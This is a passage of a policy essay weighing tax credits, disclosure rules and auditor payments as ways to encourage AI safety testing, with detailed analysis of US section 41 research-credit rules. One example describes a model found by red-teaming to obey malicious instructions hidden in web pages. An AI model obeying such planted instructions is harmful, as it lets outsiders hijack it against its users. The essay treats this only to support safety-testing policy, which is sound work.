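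The loss occurs because the two kinds of work compete for the same people. If the developer hired more staff for the benchmarks and kept all 50 hours of probing, it would prevent $410,000 of harm a week. In a simplified form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, which ignores errors in measurement, the best reward for an hour of countable work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

where *B*₁ is the value of that hour, *B*₂ is the value of an hour of uncountable work, and *d* is the number of uncountable hours that each countable hour displaces. If an hour of benchmarks displaces 12 minutes of probing, the best reward is $1,000. If it displaces 24 minutes, the best reward is zero, and beyond that the government would do better to discourage benchmarks. But if benchmark work helps the probing, for instance by producing software that both can use, the reward should be more than $2,000.

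They also prove a stronger result for cases where the work that is hard to measure is essential. A homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price and offer no bonus for punctuality. This assumes that people do some good work without a special reward. Frontier developers do test voluntarily, so the assumption has some basis here, but it fits a reluctant developer badly.

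A credit for each completed evaluation would draw staff towards evaluations that are quick to complete. A mandate that lists evaluations would draw them towards the listed ones, because a developer would be fined for skipping one of those but not for neglecting open-ended probing. A credit on all spending on safety staff should distort how they spend their time less, since it subsidises an hour of probing at the same rate as an hour of benchmarking. This is an argument for the broad research credit, though the tax authority would then have to work out which staff were doing safety work.

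Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest limiting the activities that compete with the valuable task, instead of rewarding the task itself. For AI this could mean a minimum period between the end of training and release, so that testers have time to explore before the company needs them for the next product. Companies might still use the time badly, but they would have less reason to rush, because finishing the tests early would no longer bring the launch forward.

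Another option is to have different people do the work that can be counted and the work that can't. Contractors could run the standard evaluations for a fee per test, while a separate team on fixed salaries looked for problems the evaluations missed. A developer's in-house evaluators could fill this second role, as long as nobody judged them by how many reports they wrote.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

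A developer may also prefer not to run a test if the law would require it to publish a bad result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares a rule that makes companies publish what they know about the dangers of their products with one that lets them choose. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because the information is useful to customers. But companies learn more about their products when they are allowed to keep bad results private, so the voluntary rule can be better overall.

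Suppose a test costs $4 million and has an 80% chance of a good result. Publishing a good result would bring the developer $10 million in extra sales, and publishing a bad one would lose it $30 million. If the developer can stay silent about bad results, it expects $8 million from good ones, or $4 million after paying for the test. If it must publish whatever it finds, it also expects to lose $6 million from bad results, so testing would leave it $2 million worse off on average. It therefore doesn't test, and nobody learns of a fault that it might have fixed.

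The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation requires developers that claim its 25% credit to publish their findings. In the example, the credit would cut the cost of the test to $3 million, but the developer would still lose $1 million if it tested and published. It would do better to forgo the credit, test privately and keep the $4 million.

The condition could direct public money to the least informative tests. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that another test, with the same cost and effects on sales, will give a good result. It now expects to make $6.6 million by claiming the credit and publishing, compared with $5.9 million by testing privately. So it claims the credit for this test but not for the one that is more likely to reveal a problem. Redactions would reduce this effect only if they could hide bad results, which would defeat much of the purpose of publishing.

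A duty to publish is safer when there is also a duty to test, because the developer then can't avoid publishing bad results by not testing. California's SB 53 requires publication but lets developers choose which assessments to promise. The fear of an embarrassing result gives them another reason to promise little.

Developers could still test a lot under a publication rule. The example leaves out the money a developer saves by fixing a fault before release, which could outweigh the embarrassment. It also assumes that customers don't notice when a result is withheld. If they know that a developer has run a standard test and hasn't published the result, they will probably guess that it went badly, so staying silent will gain the developer little.

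Liability can change the result too. Polinsky and Shavell (2006, working-paper version) found the same pattern when companies are liable only for carelessness. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, companies don't mind revealing the risks and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. This is presumably because customers who expect full compensation don't care about the danger. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers, and a developer might not have enough money to compensate them.

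One compromise is to give the credit only to developers who publish their method, and have them send the results to a government laboratory in confidence. Other developers could then copy the method, and a bad result wouldn't immediately reduce sales. Developers would still hesitate if the government could use the result to block a release.

### Subsidies and rivals

A subsidy can also affect developers that don't receive it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, a modest subsidy to one developer can make AI less safe overall, even if that developer cares more about safety than its rivals, because the rivals may take more risks to catch up. An enormous subsidy would avoid this by putting one company so far ahead that the race was effectively over, but few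 governments would want that.

A credit for testing should do better than the subsidy in their model, which makes computing power cheaper without any conditions. But when a credit pays for tests the developer would have run anyway, the developer can spend the savings on performance, and the credit works much like an unconditional subsidy.

They thought it would probably be much better to make the discount depend on passing a safety audit, but they had not yet modeled this. The government would then need auditors with good reason to find faults.

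### Paying auditors for what they find

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) argues that paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch would fail to motivate them. It simulates a market with 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, in which everyone gradually copies whatever strategy seems to earn more. An auditor can invest in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or do cheap audits that catch nothing. Good methods cost more than they bring in, and the government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart.

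Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be. When the auditor is good, the companies behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing and earns no bounty. It then stops investing in good methods, and the companies become careless again. In the long run, no auditor invests. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because an auditor that deters unsafe behaviour still finds no violations and so can't collect it.

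Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour it should have found. In their main example, good auditing methods cost an auditor 1 unit more than it earns from them, and the government pays 1.2 units. An auditor that uses good methods and has safe clients keeps the payment and makes 0.2 units, while one that uses cheap methods and has unsafe clients loses the payment and makes nothing. With a bounty, the first auditor would lose 1 unit and the second would break even.

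Even under this scheme, some auditors become complacent once companies are behaving well, which lets unsafe behaviour return for a while. The scheme can also lead to too much caution, because good auditors will slow companies down even when the danger is low and the benefits of speed are high. This matters less when the harm to outsiders is large, and such harm is the main reason for requiring tests.

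The simulation assumes that good methods exist and that an auditor can buy them. Bova et al. find that the payments have less effect as the gap between good audits and cheap ones narrows. For a risk that nobody knows how to measure, the gap may be close to zero, and the government would be paying auditors for work that doesn't measure the risk. Funding to develop methods would have to come before the payments, or at least alongside them.

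The scheme also requires the government to discover what the auditors missed. The FRONTIER Act's licences for evaluators have the same weakness. A regulator could create its own evidence by occasionally giving auditors a model with a planted fault. This would show which auditors could find that kind of fault, though not whether they could find one the regulator had never thought of.

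## Would a tax credit lead to more testing?

No government seems to have tried a tax credit for AI safety testing, so the best evidence comes from tax breaks for ordinary research and development (R&D). In 2021, these made up about 55% of government support for business R&D in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025, *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*). Economists measure a company's response by its elasticity, the percentage by which its R&D spending rises when the after-tax price of R&D falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises spending by 5%.

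### Small companies respond much more than large ones

In 2008 the UK extended its more generous R&D tax relief, meant for small and medium-sized companies, to somewhat larger ones. The limit on a company's total assets doubled from €43 million to €86 million, and the limits on sales and staff roughly doubled. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies just under the new asset limit with companies just over it. They grouped companies by their assets in 2007, when they had little reason to stay under the new limit on purpose. The two groups looked alike before the reform, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the relief.

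From 2009 to 2011, companies just under the asset limit spent £63,387 a year more on R&D than those just over it, a big difference given that the average before the reform was £73,977. This difference understates the effect of qualifying, because being under the limit raised a company's chance of qualifying by only about 35 percentage points. After adjusting for this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 4 and are fairly confident that it is at least 1.4. Companies under the limit also filed more patents, so they seem to have done more research and not just reported more.

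Nearly all of the extra R&D came from companies that were already doing some, which is discouraging if the aim is to reach a developer that barely tests. The relief also had a clear effect only in industries where companies tend to be short of cash. Tax relief can let such a company go ahead with a promising project that no bank will fund. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, the published version of the study, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) attribute the large effects to these companies. In the earlier version, they warned against expecting the same response from companies of every size.

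Appelt and colleagues studied companies in 19 OECD countries between 2000 and 2021. They grouped companies by country, industry and size, and tracked how each group's R&D changed when its government changed the tax rules. The elasticity was 1.3 for small companies, 1.0 for medium-sized ones and 0.3 for large ones, but the estimate for large companies is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero. For large companies in research-intensive industries, the estimate was close to zero. Large companies take longer to adjust, but even their long-run response was not clearly different from zero.

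This matters for the public cost because large, research-intensive companies do over half of all R&D in the sample, though they are only 6% of the companies that do any. On average, $1 of tax relief was associated with about 60 cents of extra R&D. Country estimates ranged from 35 to 80 cents and were highest where the rules favoured smaller companies or capped qualifying spending.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reach a more favorable overall estimate for the UK, about $2 of private R&D for every $1 of public money. But for large companies they assume an elasticity of 1.4, the bottom of the range they found for much smaller ones. If the true figure is nearer 0.3, the large-company part of the scheme was far worse value than they calculate.

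### Do frontier developers fit the pattern?

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). In size and in how much of its business is research, OpenAI resembles the companies that hardly responded to tax relief.

In other ways OpenAI looks more like the small companies, since it is fairly young, loses money and depends on investors. Appelt and colleagues found a stronger response in industries with younger companies, probably because these companies struggle to raise money. But the leading AI developers don't have that problem. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic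 had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

The R&D studies found the largest effects where tax relief eased a shortage of money. This is a problem for Arbel's argument, because he thinks developers aren't short of money and argues that a credit would change how they divide what they already have.

Arbel reasonably replies that the tax rules in these studies made nearly all R&D cheaper, so a company could respond only by doing more research in total. A credit for testing alone would make testing cheaper than other research, and a developer could respond by moving staff and chips from other research to testing. That is easier than expanding the whole research budget, so I expect the elasticity to be somewhat higher than 0.3, though nobody has measured it.

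In an earlier OECD analysis, summarised in a column on VoxEU, each euro of tax relief brought only about 0.4 euros of R&D from large companies, compared with 1.4 from small ones. Large companies did spend more on equipment and on research they bought from others, but not on their own staff and materials. If AI developers behave the same way, a credit for hiring outside evaluators might achieve more than a credit for in-house testing.

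### How much testing the money would buy

Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on testing and the government offers a 25% credit on all of it. If the elasticity is 1, the 25% price cut raises testing by 25%, or $10 million. The government then pays a quarter of the new $50 million total, or $12.5 million. If the elasticity is 0.4, testing rises by only $4 million and the government pays $11 million.

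| Elasticity | Comparable companies | New testing | Cost to government | New testing per $1 of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Small | $13 million | $13.25 million | $0.98 |
| 1.0 | Medium-sized | $10 million | $12.5 million | $0.80 |
| 0.4 | Slightly more responsive than large | $4 million | $11 million | $0.36 |
| 0 | Large and research-intensive | None | $10 million | None |

The credit costs at least $10 million in every row because it also applies to the $40 million of testing that the developer would have done anyway. At an elasticity of 0.4, the developer does $4 million more testing and still has $7 million more than it would without the credit.

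The $7 million is a transfer from taxpayers to the developer, so society as a whole hasn't lost it. But taxes discourage some useful activity. Suppose that raising $1 of tax does 25 cents of damage by doing so. The $11 million credit then costs society $2.75 million on top of the $4 million of new testing, and it is worthwhile if each extra dollar of testing prevents more than about $1.70 of harm. The test in the first section, which was worth $50 million to society and cost $20 million, would meet that threshold. If the elasticity were 0.1, it would not, because the credit would bring too little new testing to justify the cost of raising the money.

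### Paying only for increases

A government can avoid paying for existing work by giving the credit only on spending above last year's total. This is the narrower reading of the proposed 25% credit. *Impacts of R&D Tax Incentives*, a set of slides on the research, cites evidence that such credits produce more new R&D per dollar than credits on all spending.

This year's spending becomes next year's baseline, which weakens the credit's incentive. If the developer spends an extra dollar now, it earns 25 cents, but next year's credit falls by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10%, that later loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the net incentive is about 2.3 cents per dollar. With an elasticity of 0.4, a 2.3% price cut would add about $360,000 to a $40 million testing budget.

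A developer could collect more credit by bunching its spending. It would get nothing for spending $40 million every year, but if it alternated between $20 million and $60 million, it would spend the same on average and collect $10 million every other year. Models released in the low-spending years would presumably get less testing.

The more generous reading has the opposite fault. Under it, all spending qualifies once a developer has passed last year's total. A developer that goes from $36 million to $40 million earns a $10 million credit for $4 million of new work, so it gains even if the work is useless to it. Spending $1 more than the previous year would earn it about $9 million. This rule would give developers a strong reason not to cut their testing budgets, but very little reason to raise them by more than a token amount.

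A fixed baseline would work better. Suppose the government sets it at $36 million for several years, and the developer would have spent $40 million without a credit. Every extra dollar earns the full 25 cents, because it doesn't affect later credits. At an elasticity of 0.4, the developer spends $44 million and receives $2 million, a quarter of the $8 million above the baseline. The government gets the same $4 million of new testing for $2 million instead of $11 million.

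Rapid growth would erode that advantage. If the developer would have spent $100 million anyway, the credit would cost $18.5 million and add $10 million of testing. A new company also has no past spending from which to set a fixed baseline. With only about five frontier companies, a government could perhaps set each baseline individually, though each company would then lobby for a low one.

Caps improve value for money in ordinary R&D schemes but could be useless here. If only the first $20 million of testing qualified, a developer that already spent $40 million would receive $5 million, but the credit would give it no reason to do more testing.

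### Developers with no tax to pay

These sums hold only if the developer can use the credit. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). An adjusted operating loss isn't the same as a loss for tax purposes, but it suggests that OpenAI is still some way from owing income tax that an ordinary credit could reduce.

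The credit might have some value if OpenAI could save it for a profitable year. At a 10% discount rate, $10 million of tax savings is worth $6.2 million now if it arrives in five years, and $3.9 million if it arrives in ten. The 25% credit would then be worth about as much as an immediate credit of 16% after a five-year wait, or 10% after ten years. The company might discount it further because it can't be sure that it will make a profit or that Congress will leave the rule unchanged.

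Anthropic is closer to owing tax. Dina reports that it had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, on revenue of almost $17 billion, but a margin of 15% after adjustments. So a non-refundable credit could soon reward Anthropic while doing little for OpenAI, even if both ran the same tests.

A refundable credit gives the developer more than a transferable one at the same cost to the government. OpenAI would receive the full $10 million from a refundable credit. If it sold a transferable credit for 90 cents on the dollar, it would receive $9 million and the buyer would keep $1 million, but the government would still lose $10 million.

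Appelt and colleagues found that the share of companies claiming R&D relief was about 8 percentage points higher where loss-makers could get a refund, and about 9 points lower where relief covered only increases in spending. These are correlations, and countries with refundable relief may differ in other ways. More importantly, a refund ensures that the developer receives the money, but it doesn't make the developer more willing to test. If the elasticity is near zero, making the credit refundable would raise its cost from a small amount to $10 million and produce almost no additional testing.

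### What limits testing now

Evaluation costs have risen quickly but are still small for a frontier developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 test runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Testing one frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. In another project, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the software set-up around the model, so a single price for an evaluation would mean very little.

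Repeating the $40,000 exercise every week would cost about $2 million a year, which fits the estimate in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. These figures leave out much of the expensive work, such as specialist staff and experiments with human volunteers. But even the $40 million in the examples above is only 0.2% of what OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025, and a $10 million credit would cover less than five hours of that spending.

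Computing costs could grow a lot. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that most evaluations limit how much computing an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. A cheap test may therefore miss a dangerous ability. Expensive tests also help with forecasting, because a capability that is very expensive to demonstrate today will probably be affordable to many more people soon afterwards. If the $40,000 exercise used a hundred times as much computing at the same unit price, it would cost $4 million. OpenAI could easily pay that, but it might have to take the chips away from a product team, and a credit on the running costs wouldn't replace the lost sales.

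Delay is probably a bigger obstacle to testing than the cost of the tests. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes to about $109 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of extra testing would postpone about $76 million of sales, and the $10 million credit would cover less than one day of that. The true loss would be smaller, because some customers would wait and revenue isn't profit, but it could still easily exceed the cost of the tests.

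This also means the table above is too optimistic for tests that delay a release. In the example from the section on tax incentives, a test cost $8 million to run and another $12 million in delay. A 25% credit takes $2 million off the $20 million total, so the real price falls by 10%. At an elasticity of 0.4, testing then rises by 4%, and the government pays $10.4 million for $1.6 million of new work. Tests that run alongside training or after release don't cause this delay, so a credit would probably shift developers towards them.

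Skilled evaluators may be scarce too. If few people can test a model for biological risks, part of a subsidy will go towards raising their pay. If a developer increases its testing budget by 10%, from $40 million to $44 million, but salaries and other prices rise by 5%, it gets less than 5% more testing. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues raise the same concern about R&D relief, but think it less serious in the UK because inventors can move there from abroad. Higher pay would eventually attract more people into the field, though perhaps too slowly for the next few models.

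A lack of money is more likely to limit testing by outside evaluators such as METR, which does some of its work with tokens that AI companies provide. A tax credit wouldn't directly help a non-profit evaluator, which has no income tax to reduce, but a grant to pay for computing would. A refundable credit for developers that hire outside evaluators could also bring the evaluators money, but it would make them more dependent on the companies they assess.

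### The orphan drug credit

The general R&D studies can't show how companies respond when only one kind of research gets cheaper. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Arbel uses as a comparison, is a closer parallel. Its tax credit originally covered half the cost of human trials of treatments for rare diseases, which drug companies had largely neglected because so few patients would buy the drugs. A 2017 tax law cut the rate to 25%, the same rate proposed for AI safety research.

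Arbel calls the policy a success and points out that hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the following decades. But we can't tell from the approvals how much the credit contributed. The same law gave the maker of an approved orphan drug seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. For a drug with high sales, those seven years could be worth far more than the credit. Advances in genetics also made many rare diseases easier to treat.

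The 2017 cut raised a company's cost for a $100 million trial, after the credit, from $50 million to $75 million, an increase of 50%. With an elasticity of 0.4, that would reduce spending on trials by about 15%. A fall of that size would be hard to see in the number of approvals, since trials take years and many drugs approved soon after the cut had completed their trials under the old rate.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also approves medicines for sale, decides which drugs qualify. The disease must usually affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. This gives companies a reason to divide common diseases into rare ones. A disease with 900,000 patients is too common, but five subgroups of 180,000 would each fall under the limit. Some subgroups are medically real, for example when a cancer drug works only on tumours with a particular mutation. Companies would define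 others mainly to earn the credit, so the FDA can refuse a subgroup if the drug would suit other patients with the disease just as well.

The FDA needs medical expertise to make that judgement, which a tax office lacks. It can also start from the number of patients, but there is no similar count for how neglected an AI risk is. A developer could probably also divide its ordinary work into "safety" projects more easily than a drug company can divide a disease.

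The rewards for success also differ. A drug company that completes a successful trial has a medicine to sell, often at a very high price, so the credit only has to make a risky but attractive investment slightly cheaper. Completing a safety test may give an AI developer nothing new to sell, and a bad result delays the model's release.

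## Can a tax authority tell safety testing from ordinary development?

The IRS already decides which of a company's costs count as research under section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, the *Credit for increasing research activities*, which dates from 1981. Arbel names this credit as the model for a safety research credit. A testing credit would probably borrow section 41's definitions, so it matters how they apply to AI evaluations.

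### What section 41 pays for

The standard credit is 20% of a company's research spending above a base amount, which depends on its sales and past research spending. A company can instead choose a simpler formula, under which the credit is 14% of its research spending above half its average for the previous three years.

Suppose a developer spends a steady $400 million a year on qualifying research. Under the simpler formula it receives 14% of $200 million, or $28 million. If it then spends an extra $1 million on a new evaluation, its credit rises by $140,000 that year. But the extra spending also raises its average, which lowers its credit by about $23,000 in each of the next three years, so it keeps only about $70,000.

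To qualify, a company must be trying to discover technological information to help it make a new or improved product, process, technique or piece of software. Substantially all of the work must form a "process of experimentation" aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality. The costs must also count as research costs under another section of the tax code. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) notes that Congress amended this condition in July 2025 to refer to domestic research.

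The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* defines experimentation. The company must start out unsure whether or how it can achieve a result, or what the right design is, and must then evaluate alternatives. It doesn't have to succeed or go beyond what experts in the field already know. "Substantially all" means at least 80% of the work.

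Section 41 also has a list of exclusions, and several would catch AI safety work:

- Research outside the United States earns nothing, so Google couldn't claim for tests that its DeepMind staff run in London.
- Research in the social sciences earns nothing, which could rule out some studies of whether a model manipulates people.
- Developing staff training counts as a management function, although the 2025 draft by Eyal and Arbel wanted to subsidise training in secure design.

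The most important exclusion for testing covers "routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control". A related regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Definition of research and experimental expenditures*, defines quality control testing as checking whether particular units meet set specifications, not whether the design itself is appropriate. The Federal Register (1994) records that the Treasury added this clarification after commentators asked it to confirm that research includes checking whether a design meets its objectives.

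A safety evaluation of an AI model is nearly always closer to design testing than to quality control, because copies of a model are identical. A factory that plugs in every thousandth toaster is checking for defects in individual units, while an engineer who drops a prototype is finding out whether the casing should be thicker. Developers therefore have a decent argument that the exclusion for quality control doesn't apply to them, though the words "routine or ordinary" leave the IRS some room to disagree.

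### Four kinds of testing

The easiest case is a new evaluation. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but doesn't know which tasks would reveal this. It designs three sets of tasks, compares the results with experts' judgements, and discards two. The team's wages should qualify because it was uncertain about the design and systematically compared alternatives, and they would still qualify if all three sets turned out to be useless.

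The software that runs the evaluation should usually qualify too. Software for a company's internal administration has to pass a harder test, which requires it to be innovative and financially risky to develop. Software that a company builds for use in its own qualifying research is exempt from that test. A program that only prepares the reports required by state AI laws would probably face it, because the regulations list "government compliance services" as an administrative function.

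It is less clear whether a standard evaluation before release qualifies for the credit. A tester who runs a fixed set of questions and records the score isn't comparing alternatives. But the 80% rule applies to the whole development of a product. If at least 80% of the work on a new model is experimentation, the rest can count too, unless an exclusion applies to it. A standard evaluation could therefore earn the credit as a small part of a large research project.

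Timing is also a difficulty, because Section 41 excludes research after commercial production begins. The regulations treat production as beginning when a product is ready for sale or meets the company's own basic requirements for sale. A developer that refuses to release a model until it passes a safety evaluation can argue that an untested model isn't ready. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's requirements in this way. A developer without such a rule would find it harder to explain why its finished model was still under development, so existing law may slightly favour the more careful company.

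When a developer hires an outside evaluator, it can normally count 65% of the fee. The IRS's *Qualified research expenses* adds that the two must sign the agreement before the work starts, and that the developer must have a right to the results and must pay even if the research fails. The right to the results need not be exclusive, so an evaluator could also publish them. The payment rule suits testing well, because an evaluator paid only for a good result would have a reason to find one.

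The 65% rule may not penalise companies for using outsiders, although it appears to. In one of the regulation's examples, a contractor spends $90 on labour, $20 on supplies and $90 on equipment and overheads, then adds a $100 fee. The customer pays $300 and counts 65% of that, or $195. A company that did the work itself at the same cost could generally count only the $110 for labour and supplies. Outsourcing would compare less favourably if the evaluator spent nearly everything on staff.

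Some of an outside evaluator's work is not research. In another example in the regulation, an accountant keeps the records of a research project, and none of the accountant's fee counts toward the credit. The fee for an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its published safety plan probably doesn't count either. California's new registry of AI auditors covers this kind of work, so a company could pay for one of these audits and receive no credit.

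Monitoring after release mostly doesn't qualify for tax relief. It comes after commercial production has begun, much of it is routine data collection, and the regulations also exclude "debugging flaws" in a finished product. But research on the next version of the model can qualify. A developer that updates its model every month could describe a lot of its monitoring as research for the next update, often accurately.

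| Activity | Existing credit | What a new credit would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Building a new evaluation | Probably | Only a higher rate |
| Running a standard evaluation before release | Uncertain | A rule that such tests count |
| Hiring an outside evaluator | 65% of the fee, if the work is research | The rest of the fee, and audits of procedures |
| Monitoring after release | Mostly not | Coverage of work on released models |

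While nobody knows how to measure a risk, work on measuring it is plainly research. Once everyone accepts a test, running it looks more routine and is less likely to qualify for the Section 41 credit. The existing credit would therefore help pay for inventing tests, and a new one would be most useful for running them.

Companies might also be able to claim the new credit on top of the old one. Americans for Responsible Innovation designed its 25% credit to "complement" existing research incentives. If a company could claim both for the same spending, it would initially receive 39 cents in credits for each dollar spent on a new evaluation under the simpler formula. Congress would have to specify whether companies can claim both.

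### The computing bill

Section 41 lets a company count payments for the right to use someone else's computers in research. In 1989 the Treasury narrowed this by requiring that someone else own and operate the computer, that it be off the company's premises, and that the company not be its "primary user".

The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that the rule dates from when companies shared large mainframes, and that the Treasury has not revised it since. A company using cloud computing may not know which machines ran its work, or who else used them. If "primary" means more than half of the use, the company might have to find out from its cloud provider whether it was the primary user of each machine.

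OpenAI asked the Treasury in June 2026 to modernise the R&D credit rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), a column by law professor Andrew Leahey, supports the request. Leahey thinks the rule sensibly stops companies from renting their own computers back to themselves, but may also exclude companies that reserve a provider's machines for good reasons, such as security.

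This could be a particular problem for safety testing, because tests of a model with its safeguards removed should run on isolated machines that nobody else is using. A developer that has machines to itself is more likely to count as their primary user and lose the credit. The current rule may therefore make careful containment more expensive, even though poor containment has already led to break-ins at other organisations.

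Leahey would instead ask who owns the equipment in substance. If the provider owns, runs and maintains it off the customer's premises, and bears the risk that it loses value, the IRS would presume that the customer is buying a service. That seems a better rule, but it wouldn't help a developer that owns its chips, because section 41 doesn't count equipment that loses value over time as research supplies.

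Even a modernised rule would establish only whose computer was used, and for a safety credit the IRS would also need to know what it was used for. A cluster might run attacks on a model and train its successor on the same day, and the provider's invoice would show only the hours. Developers could label each job as they run it, which would be enough to classify most of the bill, but not jobs that serve both safety testing and ordinary development.

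### Safety work or capability work?

Section 41 requires the IRS to separate research from routine work, but not research that makes a product safer from research that makes it more capable, because both earn the same credit. A safety credit would make a company's tax bill depend on that second distinction for the first time. The IRS's long experience with research claims, which Eyal and Arbel count as an advantage of using the tax system, would be of limited help in drawing it.

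Suppose a developer spends $10 million attacking its new model and finds that the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The developer trains the next version on records of the attacks, which makes it harder to hijack. This protects outsiders, but it also makes the product more reliable and easier to sell.

There is no single correct way to divide the $10 million. If eligibility depends on the main purpose of the spending, the developer claims all of it or none. If the law covers only the extra testing the developer did for safety, the claim depends on what the developer would have spent otherwise. If commercial reasons alone would have justified $7 million, $3 million should count. An economist would want to use this figure because it avoids paying for testing the developer would have done anyway, but only the developer can estimate it, and the developer gains from a low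 estimate of the commercial share.

Tax law sometimes avoids this kind of argument with a fixed fraction. For example, some software serves both a company's internal administration and its dealings with outsiders. If the company can't separate the two uses and expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the total, it may count 25% of its qualifying research costs for that software. A similar rule for dual-purpose testing would count $2.5 million of the $10 million. It would pay too much for tests that are mostly product development and too little for tests that are mostly about safety, but a tax office could administer it.

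Lawmakers could also reduce the overlap by choosing which risks to cover. A developer gains little commercially from learning that its model could help someone make a pathogen, so a project to test for this is unlikely to be ordinary product development. Cybersecurity is harder, because customers pay for models that can find security flaws. Tests of reliability and truthfulness overlap with ordinary development almost completely. A credit limited to biological risks would be much easier to police than one covering the eight broad areas in the 2025 plan.

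A safety credit would need tighter versions of some of section 41's more generous rules. One lets a company count all of an employee's wages if she spends at least 80% of her working time on qualifying research. Suppose 50 researchers earn $400,000 each and spend 80% of their time on safety testing and 20% on the product. The company would claim $20 million in wages for $16 million of safety work, and a 25% credit would pay it $1 million for product development. The company would also have a reason to record at least 80% safety testing on every researcher's timesheet.

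The cost of the thing being tested is a bigger problem. Under the rules on research costs, a company can count what it spends on a "pilot model", a version built to resolve uncertainty about a design. In one example, an aircraft maker counts the full $5 million cost of a working experimental aircraft, even though it later sells the aircraft. A developer might similarly argue that it had to train a model to test it. If the training cost $100 million and the safety test $2 million, a 25% credit would be worth $25.5 million with the training included and $500,000 without it. A safety credit should exclude the cost of training any model that the developer also plans to sell.

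### How much relabelling to expect

Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety from capability the most serious objection to the credit. He says that he and Eyal-Cohen, in their article, design audits and attestations (formal statements that a claim is accurate) to deal with it. He also expects little abuse, because it would be irrational for companies to design elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research, especially when exposure would damage their reputations.

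Arbel's argument is persuasive about elaborate schemes, but a company can relabel research without one. It can do exactly the research it had already planned and describe more of it as safety work. The sums may not be small either. One per cent of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 was about $192 million, and a 25% credit on that would be worth $48 million. The argument is also in some tension with the rest of Arbel's case, because a credit large enough to change how a research director allocates chips is presumably large enough to encourage relabelling.

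Penalties would help only if auditors rejected most bad claims. Suppose the developer must repay a rejected credit plus a 20% penalty. It gains $48 million if the claim succeeds and loses $9.6 million if it fails, so it profits on average unless auditors reject the claim at least 83% of the time. With only about five frontier companies, the IRS could examine every claim. The more likely weakness is that its auditors could not tell whether the developer had described a red-teaming project correctly.

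Reputation does little to deter developers from stretching their claims. American tax returns are confidential, so customers wouldn't normally learn what a developer had claimed, and the developer could defend many doubtful claims as honest disagreements. Haykel argues that compulsory publication would let outsiders judge whether the credit was supporting meaningful research. They could assess the quality of a published evaluation, but they usually couldn't tell from the paper whether the work had cost $2 million or $20 million.

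The UK's experience with ordinary research relief shows why a government shouldn't rely on guesses about abuse. When HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, examined a random sample of claims, it found far more error and fraud than it had estimated, with the worst problems in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies. Since 2023 companies have had to send details of their projects and name any agent who helped with the claim, and many newcomers must give notice before they claim.

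The British episode suggests that a government should examine claims closely from the start of a safety credit, when it knows least about how many are wrong. The comparison is limited, because frontier developers are not much like those claimants: they are few and large, and they employ people who know the rules. Some of the British losses also came from honest mistakes.

In American cases, much depends on records. Tax Notes' *Flour Milling Company Denied Increased Research Activity Credit* reproduces a decision against Siemer, a flour miller that claimed the credit for projects such as heat-treating flour. Siemer had accounts of experiments, recipes and laboratory results, but many of the documents were undated, and their authors and sources were unknown. It also relied on one man's estimates of the hours spent on research in earlier years.

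A single case can't show how common bad claims are, and poor records don't prove that the research never happened. An AI developer should find it easier than a flour mill to show that it did the work, since its systems automatically record when each test ran, on which model and with what result. But even perfect logs don't show whether the developer ran a test to check safety or to improve its product.

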